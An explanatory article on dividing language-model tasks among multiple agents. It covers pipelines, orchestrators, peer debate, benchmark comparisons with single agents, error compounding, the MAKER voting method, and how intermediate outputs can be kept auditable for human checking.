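# Splitting a generation task among language-model agents and checking their intermediate outputs

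## What splitting a task among language-model agents means

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text so far. People use these models for long tasks such as writing research reports, changing software and analysing hundreds of documents. One model can do the whole task in a single run, or a developer can split it among several model-driven agents, so that one plans, others search or write, another reviews and another combines the parts. Developers who split a task hope for a better result. They may also want work that is easier to check, because splitting a task produces plans, drafts and figures that someone can inspect before the end.

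### The basic terms

A model reads and writes in tokens, short strings of characters that are often a word or part of a word. Its context window is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. The instructions, documents, search results and text the model has already written must all fit within this window. In the 2025 research system of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, the window held 200,000 tokens, very roughly 150,000 English words. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), the system cuts off anything beyond that limit, so the lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory at the start.

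"Agent" has no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word only for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use, and calls systems in which prewritten code fixes the path "workflows". Some people call any single model with tools an agent. Willison is uncomfortable with that usage in his commentary on Anthropic's post, also titled *Building effective agents*. A broad definition works best for discussing how to split tasks, because both workflows and self-directed systems pass work from one model run to another. An agent here is a language model run to do one assigned piece of work, with its own instructions, its own context and usually some tools, such as a search engine.

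An agent's base model is the trained model it runs on. (Elsewhere, the term often has the narrower meaning of a model before its final stages of training.) Ten agents with different job descriptions may all run on one base model, and such agents tend to make and overlook the same errors.

Decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks. In *Test-time Scaling of LLMs*, a survey of ways to spend more computation on an answer, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) distinguish decomposition by people in advance from decomposition by the model during the run. If a person lists the subtasks, the model does not have to plan them and the designer can build in checks for known weaknesses, but the list cannot adapt to the particular input. If the model chooses the subtasks, it can adapt them to the input, but it may skip a necessary one or add an irrelevant one. Many systems combine the two approaches,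 with a person writing the outline and the model filling in the detail.

An intermediate output is anything that one agent produces and another agent uses before the final result, such as a plan, a draft, a figure or a test report. A handoff is the transfer of an intermediate output, with any accompanying context, from one agent to the next. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes the process with three functions. A template φ turns a subtask's input and specification into a prompt, and the model returns a response r. One extractor, ψₐ, reads the action to take from r, and another, ψₓ, reads the information that goes into the prompt for the next subtask. The next agent does not see the rest of r. A reviewer is an agent that judges or corrects another agent's output, and the assembly is the step that combines the outputs into the final result.

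### Five arrangements

In a pipeline, each agent works on the output of the agent before it. In Anthropic's example, one call to the model writes an outline for a document, a check tests whether the outline meets certain criteria, and a later call writes the document from the outline. The check can be a few lines of ordinary code that count headings or look for a missing topic, rather than another model call. If a mistaken outline passes the check, the document will be mistaken too. Yang and colleagues treat this spread of early errors into later steps as the common problem of sequential designs.

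Independent workers produce their results without seeing each other's work, and a later step merges them. The subtasks may be different parts of one job, as when each agent transcribes one page of a scanned document. They may also be repetitions of the same job, as when several agents with different prompts check the same code for security holes. Pages are easy to merge, but opinions are harder because agents that reason separately can reach incompatible conclusions. A common solution is to take the most frequent answer, but Yang and colleagues point out that this assumes the most frequent answer is correct.

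An orchestrator-worker system adds a central agent that divides the task during the run, assigns the subtasks and receives the results. Anthropic's research system works this way. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, its orchestrator split the search among workers and compiled the names they returned. A single agent, searching step by step, did not find the answer. The orchestrator can also review the results and send out more workers. In the version Anthropic described, the workers could not coordinate with each other, and the orchestrator waited for a whole batch to finish before continuing, so one slow search could delay the whole system.

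Agents can also discuss a question as peers. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which several copies of a model answer a question separately, then repeatedly criticise one another's answers and revise their own until they agree. For example, three agents might each calculate the total cost of a loan. If one gets a different total, it reads the other two calculations and either corrects its own or shows the others where they went wrong.

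*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines these last arrangements by who may exchange messages with whom. Independent workers may exchange messages only with the aggregator, and workers under an orchestrator only with the orchestrator. Among peers, every pair may exchange messages, so n agents have n(n − 1)/2 channels. Five workers under an orchestrator therefore need five channels, while five peers have ten and twenty peers have 190, which gives a person following the discussion more channels to read. The paper also defines a hybrid, in which an orchestrator's workers may exchange a limited number of messages among themselves.

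A hierarchy has several levels because workers divide their own subtasks and pass the pieces further down. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. The top question splits into the designs' usefulness, total cost and risks. Total cost splits into construction, maintenance, non-financial costs and how to weigh present against future spending. Construction cost splits again into finding comparable projects and estimating how this one differs. If each question has its own agent, the price of one comparable project goes through the construction agent and the cost agent before it reaches the agent that writes the verdict. Each agent combines the price with other material, and some of this involves value judgements, such as how much risk a city should accept for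 a lower price.

### Why people split the work

One reason to split a task is to get a better result. A model's output grows less reliable as its context fills up, so an agent that starts with only the material for its own subtask has an advantage over one that carries everything since the beginning. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens? (2026)* explains a system for operating a phone in these terms. One agent plans without the details of execution, another decides what to do without the record of the planning, and a third carries out the actions. Splitting also allows parallel search. In Anthropic's system, each worker reads its own set of sources in its own context window and sends back only a condensed version, so together the workers cover more text than one window could hold. Each worker can also have the tools and instructions that suit its subtask. These advantages do not guarantee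 a gain. The phone system benefited on longer tasks but not significantly on short ones, and dividing a task into many pieces creates more points at which it can fail.

The other reason to split a task is to make the work easier to check, an idea that predates today's agents. Around 2018, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, were looking for a way to supervise work that no person could judge as a whole. The research group Ought's answer was factored cognition, which means breaking a difficult piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which a person has fifteen minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of whom also has fifteen minutes. If each copy also has 100 assistants, 10,000 people are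 at work two levels down. Few of them know the original question, and each contribution is small enough for somebody to look over.

Iterated amplification, a method from Christiano and colleagues, uses the same idea to train a model. A person, H, breaks a question into subquestions. The current model, X, answers each one, and H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. X then learns to predict the answers that H and X produce together. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the useful work. As X learns to answer simple questions, H can use its answers to solve slightly harder ones, X learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats. No one has to grade a complete answer to a question that is too hard for them. The way H divides questions and combines subanswers defines what counts as a good answer.

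The evidence for the method was modest. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a small network, using a hand-written algorithm in place of a person. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on the correct answers. It needed about 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the algorithm per problem, while direct training used tens of millions of examples. They acknowledged that the experiments left open whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

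Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the case for checking in its most general form. It presents a choice between supervising outcomes, which means judging a system by its final results, and supervising process, which means judging whether each step is the right one to take. Its example is a review of the medical literature on iron supplements. The steps are to clarify the question, search for candidate papers, check whether each study is a randomised trial with an acceptable risk of bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. A checker can determine whether a study was randomised without knowing whether iron supplements work.

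Ought added the condition that the subtasks must make sense on their own, and a system can appear to meet this condition when it does not. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at expert level, has a component that looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But training adjusted all the components jointly to win games, so that component need not represent the game in a way a person could read. Shen and colleagues also question the wider programme, because some tasks are sequential and hard to split into independent parts, and because judging an answer is not always easier than producing it, particularly when the answer is just yes or no.

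Iterated amplification, unlike the agent systems that developers now build, uses decomposition only during training. Christiano and colleagues expected that the finished model would generally solve problems in some other way, so even a person who had checked every subanswer during training would have none to check when the model was in use. A system of agents still decomposes tasks when it is in use, so a checker can inspect the subanswers, though this does not yet show that the final result depends on them.

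### What makes an intermediate output auditable

Suppose a technical report covers twenty bridges, with one section for each. Each section depends on a single figure, the load that the bridge can carry, and if that figure is wrong, so is the section. Each figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, a rate assumed for easy arithmetic and not measured from any model. The example doesn't specify whether one agent writes the whole report or twenty agents write a section each, whether errors are independent or clustered, or how much work a check takes.

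Suppose an orchestrator has given the bridges to twenty workers, and an outside engineer wants to audit the figure for the seventh bridge. The system must have kept the figure as the worker returned it, not just the prose of the finished section. The engineer must also be able to attribute the figure by finding out which agent produced it and from what instructions and documents. Good logging makes both possible. When users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", the developers could not see why until they added full tracing of the agents' runs.

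But a system can keep and attribute every output and still leave the engineer unable to audit the work. If the log contains only "40 tonnes", the engineer has to redo the worker's whole job by finding the inspection record and repeating the calculation. An output is checkable when judging it takes less effort than redoing it. A worker can make the figure checkable by also returning the page of the inspection record and three lines of arithmetic, provided the page really contains the numbers. The early proposals relied on this property most, since a person can supervise work beyond their own capacity only if each piece takes little effort to judge.

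The final result must also depend on the intermediate output. The agent that assembles the report may have the worker's 40 tonnes in its context and still write 44, because another document gave that number or because the model produced it unprompted. Confirming the 40 would then not verify the figure in the report. The engineer can catch a changed figure by comparing the log with the printed section. A plan or an argument is harder to check this way, because the final text may agree with an intermediate output that had no influence on it. One test is to alter the intermediate output, run the assembly several times, and compare the results with those of several runs without the alteration. Several runs of each are needed because agents can behave differently from one run to the next even with identical prompts.

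## Deciding whether to split the task

Before splitting a task, a developer should give all of it to one agent and measure how often it succeeds. This single-agent baseline needs a sample of real tasks, a way to score the results, and the same base model, tools and documents that the split system would have. The number of tasks depends on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Anthropic started testing its research system on about 20 queries, because early changes to a prompt could raise success from 30% to 80%, and a few cases are enough to show so large a difference. But a success rate near 50%, measured on 20 tasks, is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so a sample that small cannot distinguish a 50% success rate from a 60% one.

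The developer then needs to know which subtasks depend on each other's results. In the report on twenty bridges, the load one bridge can carry doesn't depend on the load another can carry, so twenty workers can look for the figures at once. If the report must also rank the bridges by which to repair first, no worker can place its own bridge without the other nineteen figures. The ranking therefore has to wait for all of them and suits a single agent. To see these dependencies, the developer can write down the subtasks and draw an arrow from each one to those that use its result. If the arrows form a single chain, splitting adds handoffs without letting any subtasks run in parallel.

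A comparison of a split system with a single agent should give both the same compute and the same information. The split system's compute includes the tokens its agents use for planning, messages and assembly, and the single agent should be allowed as many. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) point out in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that comparisons often change the tools, the retrieved documents or the length of the transcript along with the arrangement of agents. Any gain may then come from the added information rather than the division of labour.

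### Results on six benchmarks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by researchers at Google and MIT, attempts a broad comparison of this kind. The April 2026 version covers 260 configurations, each combining one model, one benchmark and one of five arrangements: a single agent, independent workers, workers under an orchestrator, peers, or a hybrid of the last two. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each configuration attempted 50 to 100 tasks on four of the benchmarks, but only 20 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which cost more to run. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate.

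| Benchmark | What the agents do | Single agent | Best split | Worst split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Research questions for an entry-level analyst | 34.9% | Orchestrator, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information spread over many web pages | 31.8% | Peers, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Carry out office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Peers, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
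| Terminal-Bench | Complete tasks on a command line | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Orchestrator, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Craft items in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On the finance tasks, an orchestrator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. In PlanCraft, every split system did worse than a single agent, and independent workers succeeded on only 17.0% of tasks. The mean change over all benchmarks and split arrangements was −0.3%, but it depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. It would be about −15% without the finance tasks and about +10% without PlanCraft.

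Independent workers came last on five of the six benchmarks. In this study their aggregator joined the outputs end to end, without comparing them or taking a vote, so the result is not evidence against systems that vote on repeated answers.

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for a diorite wall (six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern), moved the blocks to the crafting grid and made the wall. Under an orchestrator, one worker researched the recipe, a second checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third worker was necessary, and the system used tokens to coordinate the other two.

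In the finance example, the single agent searched for merger news, then for company filings with the US regulator, and then followed one lead after another without searching broadly enough. Under an orchestrator, one worker researched regulation and news, another examined the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. None of them needed another's result to begin.

The researchers argue that this difference in dependence matters more than difficulty. The finance tasks and PlanCraft score almost the same on their complexity scale, at 0.407 and 0.419 out of 1. The scale is weak evidence, because one of its three components is how much splitting hurt performance on the benchmark. The traces are more persuasive, though there are only two of them.

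### How equal the compute was

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* describes its comparison as using equal compute, but the details conflict. The researchers write in one place that they matched total reasoning tokens, at a mean of 4,800 per trial, and in another that they matched the maximum number of iterations, giving the single agent more rounds to make up for the lack of parallel work. Yet the settings in the appendix allow a single agent at most 10 iterations, while three workers under an orchestrator could each take three iterations in each of five rounds, for a total of 45.

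The researchers also report that split systems used 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens of a single agent. Those multiples match the ratios of turns (exchanges of reasoning and response), which averaged 7.2 for the single agent, 11.4 for independent workers and 44.3 for the hybrid. More turns need not mean more tokens if each turn is shorter. But the reported success per 1,000 tokens is 67.7 for a single agent and 21.5 with an orchestrator. Because the two succeed about equally often on average, the orchestrated systems must have used about three times the tokens.

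So the split systems probably had more compute. They still did worse on PlanCraft, which makes that result more convincing. Their gain on the finance task is harder to interpret, because a single agent limited to 10 iterations might have found more with 45 iterations.

The number of turns also rises quickly with team size. A curve the researchers fitted to their data predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They tried up to nine agents with two Gemini models, and the weaker one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven.

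### The 45% threshold

The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a configuration's success from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. From it they derived a rule of thumb, that splitting stops paying once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule comes from two terms. The predicted effect of adding agents, on a logarithmic scale, is

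0.040 − 0.236P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, expressed as a number of standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.170, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%.

The idea is plausible because an agent that already succeeds at most tasks has little room to improve, while coordination still uses tokens and introduces mistakes. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 nano rose from 5% alone to 35% with an orchestrator, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% alone to between 45% and 60%, depending on how the agents were arranged. The researchers report that the threshold matched the outcome in 94% of 16 model-benchmark combinations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

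But the evidence for the exact figure is thin. The 95% confidence interval for the first number, 0.040, runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be well above or below 45%. The second number is based on 260 configurations from only six benchmarks, and the 40 or so results from each benchmark are not independent evidence about which tasks suit splitting. When the researchers allowed for this, the p-value of the second term rose from 0.004 to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. The p-value for their finding that splitting works poorly on tasks with many tools also rose, from 0.002 to 0.205.

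The paper still calls saturation at high baselines its most robust result. But the term that survived the stricter test, the single agent's success rate on its own, shows only that success is generally higher on tasks where a single agent does well, not that splitting helps less on those tasks.

Chance can also produce part of the pattern. Agents vary from run to run, so if a single agent does badly on 20 tasks through bad luck, whatever replaces it will often appear to do better. Some benchmarks also don't fit the rule. Peers gained slightly on WorkBench, where the baseline was 62.9%, and an orchestrator lost 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, where the baseline was 34.4%. A developer with a high baseline should expect little from splitting, but a low baseline alone is not enough reason to split.

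### Predicting which arrangement will win

The equation as a whole predicts success rates poorly. The researchers repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the configurations and predicted the rest. In this cross-validation, it accounted for about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The full equation's sixteen additional parameters, including all the measures of coordination, raised R² by only 0.013.

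Yet the researchers report that their equation picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. The two results are compatible because the equation can rank arrangements correctly even when its predicted success rates are wrong. Suppose it predicts 50% for a single agent and 60% for peers, and the true rates are 25% and 35%. Both predictions are 25 points too high, but peers are still the right choice.

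The 87% applies to new configurations on familiar benchmarks, which is an easier test than a developer with a new task faces. The equation wrongly ranked the hybrid first for all three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus. With GPT-5.2, the orchestrator and the peers tied at 48%, against 45% for one agent. Gemini 3.0 Pro did best with peers, at 50% against 36% for one agent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash did best with an orchestrator, at 48% against 34%. The Gemini gains were much larger than the 9.2% average gain for peers in the main comparison, so splitting can still help stronger models with web research. Because the equation ranked the wrong arrangement first for all three models, a developer should run the candidate arrangements and not rely on it.

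### The error amplification figures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also reports "error amplification" of 17.2 times for independent workers and 4.4 times for workers under an orchestrator. The first figure cannot mean that independent workers fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17 times that is far more than 100%.

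The researchers estimated the two numbers at the trace level, by analysing the tokens in records of the runs to see how much extra work coordination failures cause. The task-level factor is the split system's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and they put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. Dividing their average failure rates gives 1.18 for independent workers and 1.01 with an orchestrator, so the system with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent.

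The trace-level factor also does little to predict success. In the fitted equation, neither the factor (p = 0.658) nor its interaction with the number of tools (p = 0.332) is significant, although its interaction with the single agent's success rate is (p = 0.022). Counts of particular errors give better evidence of what an orchestrator contributes. The rate at which agents failed to use information established in an earlier step was 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline and 8.3% under an orchestrator. But splitting introduces coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% under an orchestrator and 12.4% in the hybrid.

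### Equal budgets for thinking

A narrower experiment controls compute more tightly. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five arrangements that split the task among agents, all under the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends reasoning before it answers. The questions came from the FRAMES and MuSiQue benchmarks, and each requires linking several facts. For example, a question of this type might ask where the director of a particular prize-winning film was born. The agents received only the question and had no search tools.

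Tran and Kiela ran five multi-agent arrangements on Qwen3, a DeepSeek model and two Gemini 2.5 models. The sequential arrangement was closest to a single agent. A planner divided the question into steps, successive agents each took a step with an equal share of the budget, and a final agent wrote the answer from their outputs. The other four used, respectively, workers solving subtasks in parallel, workers taking different roles, two agents criticising each other's answers, and a judge picking one of several independent answers.

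With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% over all models and both benchmarks. The sequential system averaged 37.9%, and debate, the best of the five split systems, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens the single agent's lead had almost disappeared, with 42.6% against 42.3% for workers with different roles. But the split systems used more of the tokens they were allowed. On FRAMES with Qwen3 and a cap of 10,000, the single agent and the system of independent answers both scored 26.3%, but the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and the other system used 5,571.

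There were exceptions. At a cap of 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, most split systems beat the single agent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a cap of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the plain single agent 41.9%. Telling the single agent to compare at least two interpretations of the question before answering raised its score to 45.5%, so a weak prompt accounts for much of that gap. The Gemini results are also less tightly controlled than the others, because Google's documentation describes the thinking budget as a guide and the number of thinking tokens its interface reports does not match the reasoning it shows.

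On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Tran and Kiela found 124 that only the single agent answered correctly and 72 that only the sequential system did. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning. This helped when the single agent had searched too narrowly, but it also led the system away from the question. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the sequential system's reasoning but not in its final output.

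### What a message can lose

Tran and Kiela explain the disadvantage of handoffs with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the message that one agent writes from C and passes to the next. M can depend on Y only through C. A theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The message cannot carry more about the answer than the context it came from. It may carry less, as when a worker reads in an inspection record that a bridge's load limit is provisional and passes on only "40 tonnes".

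The same reasoning applies to error rates. A reader of C can first write M and then do whatever a reader of M would do, so the lowest error rate achievable from C is never higher than the lowest achievable from M.

Ao and colleagues prove more generally that a network of agents in which messages do not travel in loops cannot outperform one ideal decision maker who has all the information that enters the network. In their experiment on 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini alone was right 90.7% of the time. Relays of two, three and five agents were right 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5% of the time, while guessing among the four options would give 25%. A three-agent relay that passed on probabilities for the possible answers was right 75.2% of the time. The relays lost far more accuracy than Tran and Kiela's sequential system, which showed every agent the original question, so these results are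 closer to a worst case than to a forecast for a well-designed system.

The argument applies only if no new information enters during the task. A worker that runs a search or a test adds information that was not in C. In Ao and colleagues' experiment, access to a tool raised accuracy from 24.3% to 82.7% on questions about a synthetic knowledge base. This shows the value of the tool rather than of splitting the task, because one agent with the same tool could have the same information.

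The comparison also assumes an ideal reader, and a real model may use a long context badly. The theorem guarantees that M contains no more about the answer than C does, but M may still contain more than C′, the part of C that the model effectively takes in. A short, well-chosen message can then be more useful to the model than the full documents. The theorem also doesn't account for the work of reasoning. A large number determines its own factors, so an ideal reader needs only the number, but a real model may find the factors only if it organises the search well. Splitting the task could help organise the search even when it adds no information.

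Tran and Kiela tested the effect of degraded context by damaging the reasoning a model had just written and having it answer from the damaged text. They used Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a cap of 1,000 tokens. The single agent was still ahead when 30% of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but the sequential system was clearly better at 70%. Masking words produced a similar reversal. When words were deleted or irrelevant sentences inserted, the single agent still led at the heaviest level of damage. The experiment suggests that splitting can protect against badly corrupted reasoning. Tran and Kiela did not test long inputs here, which are the more common reason for expecting a model to use its context badly.

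### Anthropic's gain and its cost

Anthropic reported a large gain from splitting tasks that involve a lot of reading. Its 2025 research system, with Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, outperformed a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic gives only the relative gain, so the improvement could be from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%.

The system also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so splitting a task takes nearly four times as many tokens as using one agent. Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. As evidence, it reports that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web.

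We cannot infer from this 80% how much of the 90.2% gain came from extra tokens. The two figures come from different tests, and a correlation between tokens and success does not show how a single agent would perform with a larger budget. Measuring that would require running a single agent with about four times its usual token budget on the internal test that produced the 90.2% figure. Anthropic reports no such run.

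Even if most of the gain comes from using more tokens, splitting the task may make it possible to use them, since each worker has its own context window. The case for Anthropic's system therefore depends on tasks with too much material for one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* set tight limits on every agent in its BrowseComp-Plus tests, where the best average gain was 9.2%.

Splitting a task can also save time. Anthropic found that running several workers at once, each making several tool calls, cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. It recommends multi-agent systems for valuable tasks that divide into many parallel searches or involve more information than one context window can hold. It considers them a poor fit for tasks where agents must share context or depend heavily on one another, including most coding tasks. This is consistent with the small losses on SWE-bench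 Verified.

A system can also decide query by query whether to split the task. Early versions of Anthropic's orchestrator sometimes started 50 workers for a simple question, so the developers added rules to its instructions. Under these rules, a query about a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a direct comparison may get two to four workers, and only complex research gets more than ten.

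### A decision rule

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and a single agent's abilities change with each new model. A developer should therefore measure again after changing models and use the published numbers only as a guide to what to test.

1. Give the whole task to one well-prompted agent with all the tools and documents. If the results are good enough, do not split it for the sake of accuracy.
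2. If they are not, mark which subtasks need each other's results, and keep each chain of dependent steps with one agent.
3. Try splitting where many subtasks are independent, or where the material is more than one agent can use well.
4. Compare the two systems at equal total tokens, on enough tasks to detect the difference that matters. If the split system wins only by spending more, decide whether the better result or the saved time is worth the price.
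5. If the two perform equally well, split only if someone will check the intermediate outputs and a single agent cannot supply them in an equally checkable form.

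## Choosing how small to make the pieces

The report on twenty bridges needs twenty figures, each with a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95^20, or 36%. Engineers call this effect error compounding, and it gets worse quickly as tasks grow. At an error rate of 1% per step, a 100-step task has no errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task has none about once in 23,000 attempts.

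The 36% figure assumes that errors are independent. With the same average of one wrong figure per report, 95% of reports would be entirely right if each had either no wrong figures or twenty, and none would be if each had exactly one. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study that gives the same tax decisions to different numbers of workers, warns against relying on the simple product for this reason. An agent that classifies a sale wrongly will probably also get the jurisdiction, the rate and the exemptions wrong. More cases come out entirely right than the product predicts when errors cluster on the same hard cases, and fewer do when handoffs introduce new errors.

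Splitting the report into smaller pieces does not reduce the number of figures that must be right, and it adds handoffs. But small pieces cost little to check or repeat. A developer who doubts one figure can rerun one worker for about a twentieth of the price of a new report.

### One step per agent

MAKER, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, makes the pieces as small as possible by giving each agent a single step and only the information that step requires. The system sends the same prompt to the model several times and counts identical answers as votes. It stops sampling when one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes that answer to the next step and repeats the process. With k = 3, a vote might end 3–0, 4–1 or 5–2.

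Before counting answers, MAKER also discards any that are too long or in the wrong format, and asks again instead of trying to repair them. The researchers had noticed that a model whose reasoning has gone wrong tends to write long, circular answers, and that badly formatted answers often come with bad reasoning. Asking again takes little compute because each answer covers only one step.

### The chance of finishing without an error

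Let p be the probability that a model gets one step right, and suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the right answer wins after j votes have gone against it, it has j + k votes. Any particular sequence of those votes has probability p^(j+k) × (1 − p)^j. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa. The wrong answer wins, and the sequence has probability p^j × (1 − p)^(j+k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever j is. These are therefore the odds that the right answer wins the vote, and its chance of winning is

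p_sub = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Now let each agent do m steps at a time. Its whole answer is right with probability p^m. The researchers assume that its main rival is an answer with one particular step wrong, which has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The rival is again (1 − p)/p times as likely as the right answer, so p_sub does not change. A task of s steps contains s/m such pieces, and every vote must go the right way. The chance that the full task succeeds is

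p_full = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s/m).

With one step per agent and k = 1, the system accepts the first answer it gets, and the formula reduces to p^s, which is plain compounding. Larger values of k change the outcome sharply:

| Lead required, k | 1,048,575 steps, 1 error in 1,000 | 20 figures, 1 error in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0% | 36% |
| 2 | 35% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The first case is the researchers' test puzzle, which takes 2^20 − 1 moves. The second is the bridge report. With k = 2, the first two workers agree about 90% of the time, so each figure needs 2.2 votes on average. The whole report therefore takes about 44 worker runs instead of 20. The 95% holds only if the workers' errors are independent, because shared errors limit the accuracy of voting however large k is.

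The required lead grows slowly with the length of the task. When failures are rare, the chance of at least one wrong vote is about (s/m) × ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep this below a tolerated failure rate δ, a developer needs

k ≈ ln(s/(mδ)) / ln(p/(1 − p)).

The required lead in votes, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. If 1 vote in 1,000 is wrong, increasing the lead by one vote divides the chance of failure by 999, so a task 999 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. If 1 vote in 20 is wrong, the same increase divides the chance of failure by only 19.

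### What larger pieces cost

According to the formula, larger pieces do not make success less likely. They make it more expensive, because two long answers rarely match exactly. A sample is useful only if it agrees with the right answer or with its main rival, and the probability of that is p^m + (1 − p) × p^(m−1), which equals p^(m−1). Each useful vote therefore takes 1/p^(m−1) samples on average. If c is the cost of generating one step, the expected cost of the whole task is about

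c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)),

where 2p − 1 accounts for votes that cancel each other out. The cost grows exponentially with m, the number of steps per agent. How soon this matters depends on the error rate. At 1 error in 1,000, giving each agent 100 steps adds only about 10% to the cost. Giving each agent 1,000 steps multiplies it by 2.7, and 10,000 steps by about 22,000. These are calculations, and the experiment itself used one step per agent throughout.

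Suppose an agent writes all twenty bridge figures as a table, and the system counts votes for whole tables. A useful vote then costs 2.65 times as much as it would with a separate vote on each figure. The developer can avoid this extra cost without splitting the task by having the system count votes row by row, which works because no figure depends on another. Row-by-row voting would not work for a chain of moves, because two agents that disagree on the third move are solving different problems from the fourth move on.

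The cost formula also leaves out the tokens used in handoffs. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an example in which one coding agent plans, debugs and patches a program at 100 tokens per step, or 300 in all. Using a separate agent for each step adds two handoffs, each of which takes 25 tokens to send the result and 20 for the next agent to reconstruct what it needs. This brings the total to 390.

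Adding a handoff cost of h tokens to every sample in the MAKER formula gives a cheapest size for a piece, which is roughly

m ≈ √(h / (c × (1 − p))).

With h = 45 and c = 100, as in the coding example, the most efficient piece is about 21 steps long at 1 error in 1,000 and about three steps long at 1 error in 20. The best piece size therefore shrinks as errors become more frequent and grows as handoff overhead increases. Both formulas treat the error rate per step as constant. If a model makes more errors as its context fills up, the best piece is smaller than the formulas predict.

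### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for twenty disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In 2025 tests that the MAKER paper cites, reasoning models writing out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but failed with more.

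The researchers first measured how often various models got a single move wrong. They chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, because it had by far the lowest expected cost of the commercial models. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors but cost more. gpt-4.1-mini needed k = 3 for a 95% chance of success. Each agent received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the new position. The system finished all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

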